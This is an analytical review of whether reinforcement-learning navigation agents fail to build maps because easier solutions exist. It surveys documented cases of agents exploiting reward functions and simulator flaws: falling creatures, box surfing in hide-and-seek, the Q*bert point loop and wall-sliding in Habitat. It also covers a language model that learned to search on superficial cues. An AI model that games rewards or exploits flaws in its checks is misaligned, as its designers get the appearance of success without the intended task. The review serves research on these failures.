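In *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017) trained agents with different kinds of memory on a version of PointGoal navigation and tested them in a new building. Goals were up to 32 steps away, and an agent succeeded if it got within three steps of the goal. With depth images and a limit of 39 steps, an agent that received only the current image succeeded in 21.9% of episodes, one that received the four most recent images in 56.1%, and one with an LSTM in 71.3%. With 199 steps, the success rate rose to 62.2% for the agent with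 four images and 88.5% for the one with an LSTM.

With only four images, agents succeeded about 70% as often as they did with a full recurrent memory. That is a strong result for such a simple solution, although the longer memory still helped. However, Gupta and colleagues trained their agents to imitate shortest paths instead of using reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can do with a short memory, but not whether agents trained by reinforcement learning would rely on one even if a longer memory were available.

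*GOAT-Bench* (2024) tested a reinforcement-learning agent with a longer memory. The agent had to find a series of goals in the same house, so remembering the house should have helped it find the later ones. When the researchers erased its memory after each goal, its success rate fell only from 16.8% to 14.9%, and its SPL from 9.4 to 9.0. They suggest that the memory failed to capture useful information about the house. This looks like the result of a trivial solution, but with a success rate of 16.8%, the agent may just have learned the task badly.

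If "trivial" meant "without a map", the conjecture that trivial solutions keep agents from learning maps would be true by definition, because any agent that lacked a map would have found a trivial solution. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of how trivial a solution is. They could, for instance, train agents with a limited memory and see how much reward they earn. Wijmans and colleagues did something like this for blind agents when they limited the memory to 256 steps or fewer, but they did not do it for sighted agents. For the conjecture to hold for sighted agents, those with a short memory would have to do nearly as well as those with a long one.

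### Wall-following

Following walls seems to be a simple solution. *Learning to Navigate in Indoor Environments* (2019) points out that traditional methods similar to the Bug algorithm have no explicit internal representation of their surroundings.

The blind agents provide the best evidence of a map, even though they spent most of their time near walls and might well have looked as if they were following a simple rule. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance. A simple rule doesn't explain these agents' performance, because they took shorter paths than the Bug algorithm and depended on hundreds of steps of memory. Whether a solution is trivial depends on what it requires of the network, which researchers can't determine from the agent's path.

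Wall-following also weakens the claim that blindness removed the trivial solutions. With an oracle telling it which way to turn, the Bug always reached the goal, with an SPL of 46. If the shortest path to the goal is 10 m, the Bug walks about 21.7 m at 46% efficiency, or 87 forward steps. A successful blind agent, at about 66% efficiency, walks about 15.2 m, or 61 steps. If we ignore turns and assume that each makes progress at an even rate, the discounted reward is about 7.7 for the Bug and 8.8 for the blind agent.

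A rule with almost no memory can therefore earn roughly 87% of what the trained agents earned, at least if it turns the right way at each wall. An agent without the oracle would earn less, but probably still a good part of the total. The blind agents therefore had a simple solution available but still learned a better one. Defenders of the conjecture can reply that only a solution that earns nearly all the reward should count as trivial. That restriction is reasonable, but it means that an easy way to earn *some* reward does not keep agents from building maps.

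### The gap in the first premise

The conjecture's first premise is that deep reinforcement learning takes a trivial solution wherever one exists. The cases Wijmans and colleagues point to are exploits. But a sighted agent that steers around furniture isn't using an exploit, so the premise can explain why it lacks a map only if it also holds for simple solutions that aren't exploits.

Exploits are poor evidence that trivial solutions keep agents from learning structured strategies. An agent that finds an exploit typically earns at least as much reward as it would by doing what its designers wanted, and often more. Its behaviour needs no explanation beyond the fact that training reinforces behaviour that earns reward. But if a map would let a sighted agent take shorter paths, the trivial solution earns less than the structured strategy, and training should favour the map. If the agent still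 didn't learn to build one, something in the learning process would have to be preventing it.

Brittle solutions are somewhat better evidence. During training they yield about as much reward as the intended solution, so reward alone cannot explain why agents learn them, and they often seem to be easier. This supports a weaker premise, that training tends towards the easier solution when the rewards are nearly equal. But if an easier solution yields as much reward as a map would, the map is of no use for the task, which is already the rival explanation for why sighted agents lack one.

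The sighted agents of 2019 are close to this situation. The best had an SPL of 0.948, so a better map could have improved its score very little. Their results cannot show whether an easy solution prevents an agent from learning a map or merely makes the map unnecessary.

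## Documented cases of agents finding unintended solutions

The three works that Wijmans and colleagues cite all report solutions that the researchers had not intended. Evidence for the second premise, that trivial solutions keep agents from learning structured strategies, would come from cases in which agents could have learned a strategy that earned more reward but learned one that earned less.

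### Creatures that fall instead of walking

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions by other researchers. They come from evolutionary computation, not deep reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate designs with a "fitness function", copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. Like reinforcement learning, it improves a score by trial and error. But it selects among whole designs, whereas a policy-gradient method adjusts one network according to how each action turned out, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

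In the best-known anecdote, Karl Sims tried in the early 1990s to evolve simulated creatures, built from connected blocks, that could move across the ground. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall body has potential energy, which a fall turns into speed, and some creatures added a somersault to travel farther. Sims then let each creature settle before scoring began, so that the initial fall no longer counted, and eventually got creatures that walked. Falling seems to have kept walking from evolving. But Lehman and colleagues, who recount the anecdote, don't report how fast the walkers were, so falling may have been the better way to score.

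Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This often produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. To rule out towers, Krcah switched to scoring the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures then reached almost ten times the height of the earlier jumps without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they toppled head first so that the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

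Another case is closer to map-building because the intended strategy required memory. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetime. They presented each network with a series of objects, rewarding it for eating food and punishing it for eating poison. Which objects were edible changed each generation, so each network had to learn and remember which ones to eat. But the researchers had always alternated food and poison. The networks that evolved had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. They needed only to remember how the last object had turned out and do the opposite with the next one. This strategy stopped working when the researchers randomized the order.

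In this case, a trivial solution clearly took the place of a structured one, and it probably also scored better. A network that learned which objects were poisonous would have had to taste each new object at least once, while a network that relied on the alternation could make only one mistake.

Two other exploits in the collection come from video games. During the development of NERO, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them climb vertical walls, which was presumably quicker than going around. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. In the Atari game Q\*bert, a program found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to the next level and kept awarding points. The best score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million, which ordinary play could hardly have matched. The program was a neural network,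 as in deep reinforcement learning, but it was trained with an evolutionary algorithm.

In one anecdotal counterexample, an easy, nearly perfect solution did not prevent evolution from finding a perfect one. Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether there was food beneath them and which way the trail turned, but not where it ended. The researchers expected the best ones to walk one step too far and accept a small penalty, which would have earned nearly all the reward without any need for memory. In one run, however, evolution produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end of the trail. Counting is more structured than reacting to the ground underfoot, although a fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length.

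Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers submitted these stories because the results had surprised them, so they had no reason to submit one about a loophole that evolution failed to find. The collection therefore shows that exploits are common, but not how often a learning process misses one.

### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

The second work, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), does use deep reinforcement learning. It trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes, and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to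 prepare, and neither team earns any reward. After that, each hider earns 1 at every step while all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. Both teams lose 10 for straying too far from the play area. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents trained with PPO by playing against each other, and went through six stages:

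| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early on |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers "surf" on boxes | About 380 million |
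| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort | Later still |

Box surfing exploits a flaw in the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do this even when it is not touching the ground. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so a seeker that stands on a box and grabs it can push itself along and take the box with it. A real person standing on a box would need something other than the box to push against. To use the exploit, a seeker had to drag a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, ride it to the fort and jump in.

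Surfing hardly seems a trivial solution. At 240 steps per episode, 380 million episodes come to about 91 billion steps, roughly 45 times as many as the blind navigation agents needed. The seekers also had to know how to use ramps before they could learn to surf.

As far as anyone can tell, box surfing did not displace a better strategy. The hiders had locked the ramps away, which removed the seekers' only known way into a fort, and surfing let the seekers in again. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, but the exploit led to another strategy because the hiders now had to lock the boxes as well. This defence was only partly effective. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked everything, and the hiders' reward kept falling.

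The earlier stages are evidence against a strict reading of the second premise. The hiders first learned an easy solution, running away, but they went on to build forts because the seekers got better at chasing and running away became less effective. In hide-and-seek, a team's opponents keep making its easy solutions less rewarding. PointGoal navigation has no opponents, so an agent that earns most of the reward by following walls can keep earning it throughout training.

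### Cruder strategies in simpler games

An appendix to the hide-and-seek paper has evidence that bears more directly on the conjecture. Baker and colleagues made the environment progressively less varied, and in some versions fewer of the six stages appeared. With walls and rooms in place, all six still appeared when they reduced each team to one agent, even when they also used seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, only four appeared. Without walls and with one agent per team, only two appeared, and the hiders merely ran away and held boxes in front of them as shields. There were still two stages when they also fixed the starting positions.

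It is unclear whether the shields were a trivial solution that kept the hiders from learning to build forts. Removing the walls also made forts harder to build, since a hider could no longer use a wall or the corner of a room as part of one, and a lone hider had nobody to help carry boxes. Baker and colleagues call the discovery of tool use a difficult exploration problem, because only a very specific series of actions leads to more reward. The hiders may therefore have used shields because they never came across anything better. The appendix doesn't give the reward that the shields earned, so they may also have worked about as well as a fort.

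The agents do not seem to need a varied environment either. In a much simpler one, with a single room and a layout that varied only in its doors, they still progressed from chasing to building forts, using ramps and defending against ramps. Agents could not lock the ramp in this version, so the hiders pulled it into the room before blocking the doors.

A variant of hide-and-seek with food comes closest to what the second premise describes. Three hiders could earn extra reward by eating, but only while all of them were hidden. Food appeared in a central square, and whenever a hider ate it, more appeared elsewhere in the square. To collect as much as possible, the hiders had to build a fort that enclosed the entire square. They learned to do this after about 15 billion steps of experience when each side of the square was a sixth as long as the play area, and after about 45 billion when it was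 a fifth as long. When it was a quarter as long, they ignored the food and settled on a small fort that protected only themselves.

The hiders stayed with the small fort, which was easier and earned part of the reward, although a large fort would have earned more. This is what one would expect if easy solutions hinder agents from learning harder ones, but there are other possible explanations. The hiders had eight boxes, and the perimeter of the largest square was 25% longer than that of the next largest, so they may not have had enough material or time to enclose it. They may also have needed much longer training, since the step from a sixth to a fifth had already tripled the training time.

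In another game, the hiders' only task was to stop the seekers from eating 50 pieces of food. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion steps, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed the seekers while a third followed with a box, without blocking the other hiders' way out. Trapped seekers could not eat anything, so this strategy was probably better than the expected fort. Agents that do not develop an expected strategy have not necessarily settled for a worse one.

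### Sliding along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2020) examined whether agents that do well at PointGoal navigation in the Habitat simulator also do well on a robot. It found that agents had learned to exploit the simulator by sliding along walls when they hit them.

Suppose that an agent in contact with a straight wall tries to step forward at an angle $\theta$ to it. With sliding on, the simulator moves it along the wall by

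$$0.25\cos\theta \ \text{metres}.$$

At an angle of 30 degrees, the agent still moves about 0.22 m, or 87% of a normal step. A robot in the same position would stop until it turned. An agent that trains with sliding can therefore steer badly and lose little progress.

Sliding also helped agents because of how the simulator measured distance. For each step, it measured the straight line from the agent's old position to its new one, even if that line went through a wall. An agent that slid around a corner could thus appear to have cut through it, and Kadian and colleagues describe some of the resulting paths as "better than optimal". SPL cannot rise above 1, however short the path, but distance saved at corners could make up for detours elsewhere.

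To compare simulation with reality, Kadian and colleagues trained nine agents for 500 million steps each. The agents differed in what they saw (colour images, depth images, or depth estimated from colour images) and in the simulator settings used during training. The researchers then arranged cardboard boxes in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 m lab and scanned each layout into Habitat. Each agent made five trips in each layout, repeated three times, both in the simulator and on a wheeled robot. This gave 405 runs in the simulator and 405 on the robot.

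With sliding on, nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18, and it rose to 0.844 when the researchers switched sliding off for the simulated tests and changed nothing else. The correlation for SPL rose from 0.603 to 0.875. Figures based on nine agents are not very precise, and the first correlation was bound to be low because almost every simulated score was close to the maximum. But those scores were high partly because sliding hid the differences between good and bad steering.

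Kadian and colleagues also tested the agents in the much larger Gibson buildings. The results for the three agents that used depth images show how much each depended on sliding. Two of them had trained without sliding but with random movement errors meant to imitate the robot's.

| Training of the depth agent | SPL in Gibson, sliding on | SPL in Gibson, sliding off | SPL on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
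| With sliding, no movement errors | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Without sliding, half-strength errors | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Without sliding, full-strength errors | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The agent that had trained with sliding lost nearly half its score when it could no longer slide. The other two lost less, though one still fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Those two had also trained with movement errors, so sliding may not account for the whole difference. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their results from the robot are less dramatic. Among the three depth agents, the one trained with sliding came second. Among the three that used colour images, it came first, with an SPL of 0.61 against 0.33 and 0.44. However, the lab was a single small room, with fewer places to get stuck than a furnished house.

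In the first column of the table, where sliding was on, both agents trained without sliding scored higher than the agent trained with it. If SPL is a fair guide to reward, the agent trained with sliding failed to learn a better policy that existed for its own training conditions. Sliding may have kept it from learning that policy by removing the need to steer carefully. But practice with movement errors could also have made the other agents better navigators, and the pattern does not hold for agents with colour images. With sliding on, the colour-image agent trained with sliding scored 0.62, while the other two scored 0.56 and 0.58.

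Sliding makes up for poor steering next to an obstacle, but it does not replace a map, because the agent still has to decide which door to take. Kadian and colleagues compared the less noisy of the two depth agents trained without sliding with a hand-written wall-follower that never got stuck and always took the better way round an obstacle. In Gibson without sliding, the trained agent had an SPL of 0.59 and the wall-follower 0.46. On trips of more than 10 m, the trained agent scored 0.23 and the wall-follower 0.05. The trained agent had evidently learned something about finding its way that a simple rule could not supply, although the experiment does not show what it was.

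After these findings, the organizers of the 2020 Habitat competition switched sliding off. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) explain in *ObjectNav Revisited* that video game engines commonly use sliding because it gives human players smoother control, and that several other research simulators enabled it by default. Sliding remains in use, and Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) found in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* that it also affects what agents learn to perceive.

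*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through Matterport3D buildings. With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included a collision. With sliding off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Without retraining the agents, the researchers then added a simple safeguard that blocked forward steps likely to hit something, turned the agent towards open space and handed back control. With sliding still off, this raised the success rates of five agents by 6.9 to 29.3 points. Much of the loss had therefore come from agents getting stuck, and they could still find their way at least partly. Like the agents that ran past the coin but still dodged obstacles, they relied on an easy solution for one part of the task but had learned other parts properly.

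### Choosing tools by superficial cues

The recent paper *Spurious Tool Use* examined more directly how an easy solution and a real skill develop together. It trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on the final answer. The paper added a cue to every factual question, such as a label that resembled an entry in a web index, but not to the mathematics problems. During training, the model could decide to search because the question called for it or because it saw the cue, and either habit would earn the same reward.

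To tell these habits apart, the researchers added the label to mathematics problems, where a web search doesn't help. On school-level problems not used in training, the label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Two other cues had weaker effects, of 9.5 and 20.1 points.

The threshold of about 80%, below which the habit largely vanished, comes from tests with one cue, an instruction about the format of the answer. The researchers varied the share of the cue's appearances that came with a factual question. When that share was 100%, the cue raised the rate of searches on advanced mathematics problems by 21.7 points. The effect was 11.7 points at 80% and zero at 70%. Each figure comes from a single training run of only 30 updates, so the threshold is approximate.

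The agent did not learn to respond to every cue. When the researchers instead added labels that suggested programming to the mathematics problems, the labels led to few unnecessary uses of Python on factual questions. They favour the explanation that the agent had learned to answer factual questions by searching (its accuracy on these rose from about 45% to 75%) but had barely improved at mathematics. Putting the programming labels on the factual questions also had little effect on searches, at most 3.5 points. The false association therefore seems to require both a skill the agent has already acquired and a cue that suggests the matching tool.

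The agent learned to search, and the superficial cue then became a trigger for that skill. This is almost the reverse of the second premise, in which an easier way to earn reward keeps an agent from learning the skill. The agent could still tell when a search was pointless, since it hardly ever searched on mathematics problems without the label, but the cue sometimes overrode this ability.

The researchers got rid of the habit by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 from its reward for each unnecessary use. The effect of the cues on searches fell to 0.3 points or less, and overall accuracy did not fall. The original reward did not distinguish between good and bad reasons for searching, so training had not discouraged the bad ones.

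### Getting stuck with an easy solution

An agent can adopt a solution only if it finds it by trial and error, starting from what it can already do. The flaw that makes box surfing possible was in the simulator from the first episode, but the seekers did not use it for hundreds of millions of episodes. The cases therefore do not show that deep reinforcement learning takes a trivial solution wherever one exists, which is the first premise. Even the weaker premise, that training tends towards the easier solution when the rewards are nearly equal, needs the further condition that the solution is easy to find.

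The most suggestive evidence for the second premise comes from cases where researchers closed a loophole. Only then did Sims's creatures walk and the robots in NERO go around the walls, though both behaviours had been possible all along. But the easier behaviours probably scored at least as well, which could explain these results even if they didn't make the intended behaviours harder to learn.

Only the hiders that ignored the food and the depth agent that trained with sliding may have earned less than they could have. The hiders' case would be fairly easy to investigate further. Researchers could take hiders that had learned to enclose a smaller square and continue their training with the largest one. If these hiders learned to enclose it and kept doing so, a large fort must have been both possible and worthwhile, and the original hiders missed it because of the way they learned. If they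 also ended up building small forts, the task was probably too hard, or the extra food was not worth the effort.

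## How an easy solution can keep a harder one from being learned

The hiders that ignored the food and the depth agent that trained with sliding may have missed a better strategy because they were already earning reward with an easier one. Several accounts of how neural networks learn could explain this, but they predict different outcomes.

### Prevented, delayed or not worth learning

Suppose an agent finishes training with an easy solution and without the structured strategy its designers hoped for. There are three possibilities:

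- The structured strategy was not worth learning, because even an agent that had mastered it would earn no more reward than the easy solution does.
- The easy solution delayed it. The structured strategy earns more, and the agent would learn it with further training, but later than it would have without the easy solution.
- The easy solution prevented it. The structured strategy earns more, but the agent would not learn it however long training went on.

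The conjecture's second premise, that trivial solutions keep structured strategies from emerging, is true only if trivial solutions prevent agents from learning those strategies or at least delay the learning for a long time. If a structured strategy was not worth learning, the rival explanation is correct and the trivial solution did no harm.

To find out whether a strategy is worth learning, researchers can measure the reward of an agent that has mastered it. They also need to train a similar agent without the easy solution, to check whether the strategy is just hard to learn. Determining whether the easy solution prevents learning or only delays it is more difficult, because no finite training run can show that an agent would never learn something. The blind agents trained for about 2 billion steps. If an easy solution made map-building take ten times as long for a sighted agent, a researcher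 who stopped training after 2.5 billion steps would find no map and might wrongly conclude that none could emerge.

### Reacting instead of remembering

*Learning with a Mole* makes an argument specifically about maps, using the example of an agent that enters a room and walks in a circle, seeing an obstacle in the middle. Later the agent is about to walk into the obstacle, and the training signal calls for steering away. The agent could learn to do this by reacting to what is in front of it, which takes no memory, or by consulting a map built from everything it has seen so far. If both ways satisfy the training signal, the paper argues, training will favour reacting, for two reasons.

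The recurrent memory holds far less than the agent observes, so the network has to learn what to keep. If information helps with only one step, the network can use it to choose an action and then discard it at the next memory update. An agent that only reacts to what it currently observes never needs to keep an obstacle's position for longer than that.

The other reason is the vanishing gradient problem. To learn that an observation from 100 steps ago matters now, a recurrent network must pass the error signal back through all 100 updates of its memory. If each update shrinks the signal by 5%, only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, arrives. Learning to react to the current observation doesn't require passing the signal back through earlier updates, so the network gets a strong signal for it from the start.

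The paper makes this argument about agents that learn by imitating shortest paths, to motivate a new training method. Much of it should apply to reinforcement learning too, since PPO also trains a recurrent network by passing gradients back through time. But fading gradients can't entirely prevent agents from learning to use long memories, because the blind agents came to depend on hundreds of steps of memory. Those agents used an LSTM, whose gates help preserve the gradient.

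The argument also assumes that reacting and remembering work equally well. That is true of an obstacle in plain view, but not of a dead end the agent has explored and can no longer see. An agent that only reacts will sometimes enter it again and lose reward, so training favors better memory. *Learning with a Mole* answers the objection that a map may be unnecessary if training doesn't naturally produce one by arguing that an agent with a map should be more robust, especially on a real robot, because an agent that only reacts is more likely to rely on quirks of the simulator. Designers therefore have a reason to want a map, but the simulator's reward doesn't reflect it, so training may still not favor learning one.

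The easy solution can also depend on memory. The driving networks that repeat their own last action can do so only because they receive a history of observations. Wen and colleagues point out that, in theory, this history should help a network remember a pedestrian who has passed out of sight behind a car. In practice, networks with a history often match the human drivers' recorded actions better but fail when they control a car.

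### Gradient starvation

A more general explanation is based on how errors drive learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a common feature of the data keeps a network from learning a rarer but equally informative one.

Imagine a network that learns to recognize one class of pictures. All the pictures in the class have feature 1, a fraction $\lambda$ of them also have feature 2, and no other pictures have either. Let $\alpha$ be the network's response to feature 1 and $\beta$ its response to feature 2. The higher their sum, the more confident the network is that a picture with both features belongs to the class. If we fix the network's output weight at 1 to keep the formula short, the response to feature 2 grows at the rate

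$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{\lambda}{1+e^{\alpha+\beta}} .$$

The fraction $1/(1+e^{\alpha+\beta})$ is the network's remaining error on pictures with both features. At the start, when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are near 0, it is a half. Once $\alpha$ reaches 5, it is below 0.007. The network then learns feature 2 about 75 times more slowly than at the start, even if it has learned nothing about that feature yet, because feature 1 already gives the right answer and there is hardly any error left to learn from.

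Tachet des Combes and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the network can learn about the rarer feature. If training stops when the network classifies every picture in the class with 99.99% confidence, and a tenth of those pictures have feature 2, its confidence on a picture with only that feature will be at most 72%. If a hundredth have it, the limit is 52%, little better than a guess. The derivation relies on strong simplifications, including a clean separation between the classes. In this model $\beta$ never stops growing, so starvation delays the learning of feature 2 but doesn't prevent it, though the delay can be very long.

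They also tested the effect on photographs of cats and dogs, making all the dogs brighter and all the cats darker. The altered pictures still contained everything that normally distinguishes a cat from a dog. A standard network learned to classify them perfectly, but it got only 43.2% of unaltered pictures right, which is worse than guessing.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ when training is complete. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

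$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0 ,$$

that is, if strengthening feature $i$ leaves the network with a weaker response to feature $j$. The paper proves that this happens when a network learns to tell two classes apart using two features of unequal strength, provided that learning about one affects learning about the other. The proof assumes a very wide network and a penalty on large weights. Unlike the 2018 result, it concerns the end point of training, so more training would not remove the effect. But it shows only that the weaker feature gets a smaller response than it otherwise would, not that the network ignores it.

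In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, and the network used the horizontal coordinate almost exclusively. Neither longer training nor several standard ways of improving generalization changed this.

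The paper also describes a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. The network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either way it makes no errors on the book. Once it follows the arrows, there are no errors left to make it learn anything else, even though the book contains plenty of information about chess. According to the paper, the problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess, rather than that it learns to follow the arrows.

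An easy solution that always works makes the agent's results more predictable. Its reward then differs less from what the network predicted, so a policy-gradient method has less to learn from. A sighted agent that sometimes gets stuck in a dead end still gets a learning signal from its failures, though perhaps a weak one if they are rare. In another experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, a network learned to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. The network was right about 94.6% of people overall but only 40.4% of blond men, so it had evidently learned to rely partly on gender, and the exceptions were too rare to correct this.

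### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks with an easy solution available, then trained them again without it. This is the kind of comparison needed for the second premise, though the networks were not agents.

They built artificial datasets in which several features each predicted the right answer. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the two classes. The simplest feature needed one piece, with one class on each side. For more complex features, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, which requires four or six pieces.

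To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that it no longer predicted the class. In one test, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Shuffling all 249 complex features had no effect on the network's ability to separate the classes, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and got every answer right. The networks could therefore learn the harder solution, and failed to only when the easier one was present.

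In that test the complex features were not worth learning, since the simple one already gave perfect results. In a further experiment, more relevant to the conjecture, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature unreliable, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. An extensive search over training settings, such as the learning rate, did not improve this. When the simple feature was absent, the networks reached 100%.

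This is a clear case of an easy solution keeping networks from learning a better one, but the limited number of training examples may have contributed. The networks got about 98% to almost 100% of the training examples right, more than the simple feature alone would allow, so they must have partly memorized the exceptions. That would have removed the errors that might otherwise have led them to the complex features. An agent that trains in hundreds of buildings, with constantly changing starting points and goals, should find it harder to memorize the cases where an easy solution fails.

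Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a "feature". They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. This setting still differs considerably from that of recurrent agents that act in houses. Acting also adds a difficulty, because a reinforcement learning agent's training examples depend on its own behaviour, while the networks in these experiments received examples of the complex features throughout training, whether or not they used them.

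### Rewards that lead the wrong way

An agent can fail to discover a good strategy because the first steps towards it earn less reward than its current behaviour. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such problems deceptive. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied deception by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In ordinary "fitness-based" runs, each network's score depended on how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored better than a robot that had started along the correct, roundabout route.

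For comparison, Lehman and Stanley used novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere earlier robots have not. They also tried choosing networks at random. They ran each method 40 times on each maze.

| Method | Easier maze: runs solved | Easier maze: average attempts needed | Harder maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
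| Novelty search | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Random selection | 21 | – | 4 |

In the easier maze, the dead ends made finding a solution take three times as long. In the harder one, they mostly prevented a solution within the 250,000 attempts allowed per run, and rewarding progress worked no better than choosing at random. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the ordinary method, when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls so that robots could also do something new by wandering outside the maze.

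In *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn*, Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009) also studied strategies that require learning within a lifetime, by evolving networks for a T-shaped maze. They found that evolution tends to settle on fixed rules of thumb, which raise the score sooner than an ability to learn does. Novelty search did significantly better.

The blind agents are rewarded for progress along the shortest walkable path, so they lose reward when they enter a dead end. This avoids the most obvious form of this trap. Any deception would have to arise during learning, if an agent's early, clumsy attempts to use a map earned less than following walls or steering around furniture. These results also come from evolutionary methods, so they may not carry over to policy-gradient methods.

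### Learning one thing at a time

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a closely related problem in reinforcement learning. In their simplest example, an agent finds itself in one of two situations and chooses between two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in situation 1, action 2 earns the same in situation 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities that the agent chooses correctly in each situation. One of the network's weights affects both situations and makes action 1 more likely at the expense of action 2. Improvement in one situation therefore makes the other worse, and the calculation gives

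$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=2\,[J_1(1-J_1)]^2-J_1(1-J_1)\,J_2(1-J_2),$$

with the same formula for $J_2$ when the two are swapped. If the agent is right 10% of the time in situation 1 and 50% of the time in situation 2, $J_1$ changes at a rate of about $-0.006$ and $J_2$ at about $+0.10$. The agent gets worse at what it was already bad at. After it has mastered situation 2, its overall performance can stay almost flat for a long time before it begins to learn about situation 1.

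This plateau depends on the agent gathering its own data. Schaul and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which the network sees the correct action every time. If $u$ is the probability of the correct action, the learning signal is proportional to $1-u$ in supervised learning but to $u(1-u)$ in reinforcement learning. At $u=0.01$, these factors are 0.99 and 0.0099, so the reinforcement learning agent gets a hundredth of the signal because it tries the correct action only one time in a hundred.

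The plateaus largely disappeared when the agent learned from random actions or used a separate network for each situation. In the two-situation problem, plateaus only delay learning, because the only stable end point is to master both situations. But in a version with eight situations, the agent tended to learn the later ones one by one, and each took exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues caution that plateaus do not occur everywhere in deep reinforcement learning, and suggest that some common training techniques may prevent them.

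In their example, each situation has its own reward, so an agent that has mastered situation 2 can still gain the full reward from situation 1 by learning about it. An agent with a trivial solution has much less to gain from learning a map, because it already collects most of the reward it would get with one.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an invented illustration, not measurements. At the start of each episode, an agent chooses between an easy strategy, which earns $R_{\text{easy}}$, and a map strategy, which earns $R_{\text{map}}$. It chooses the map with probability

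$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},$$

where $\theta$ is a number that training adjusts. This is a softmax choice between two options. The expected reward is $pR_{\text{map}}+(1-p)R_{\text{easy}}$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is

$$p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{map}}-R_{\text{easy}}).$$

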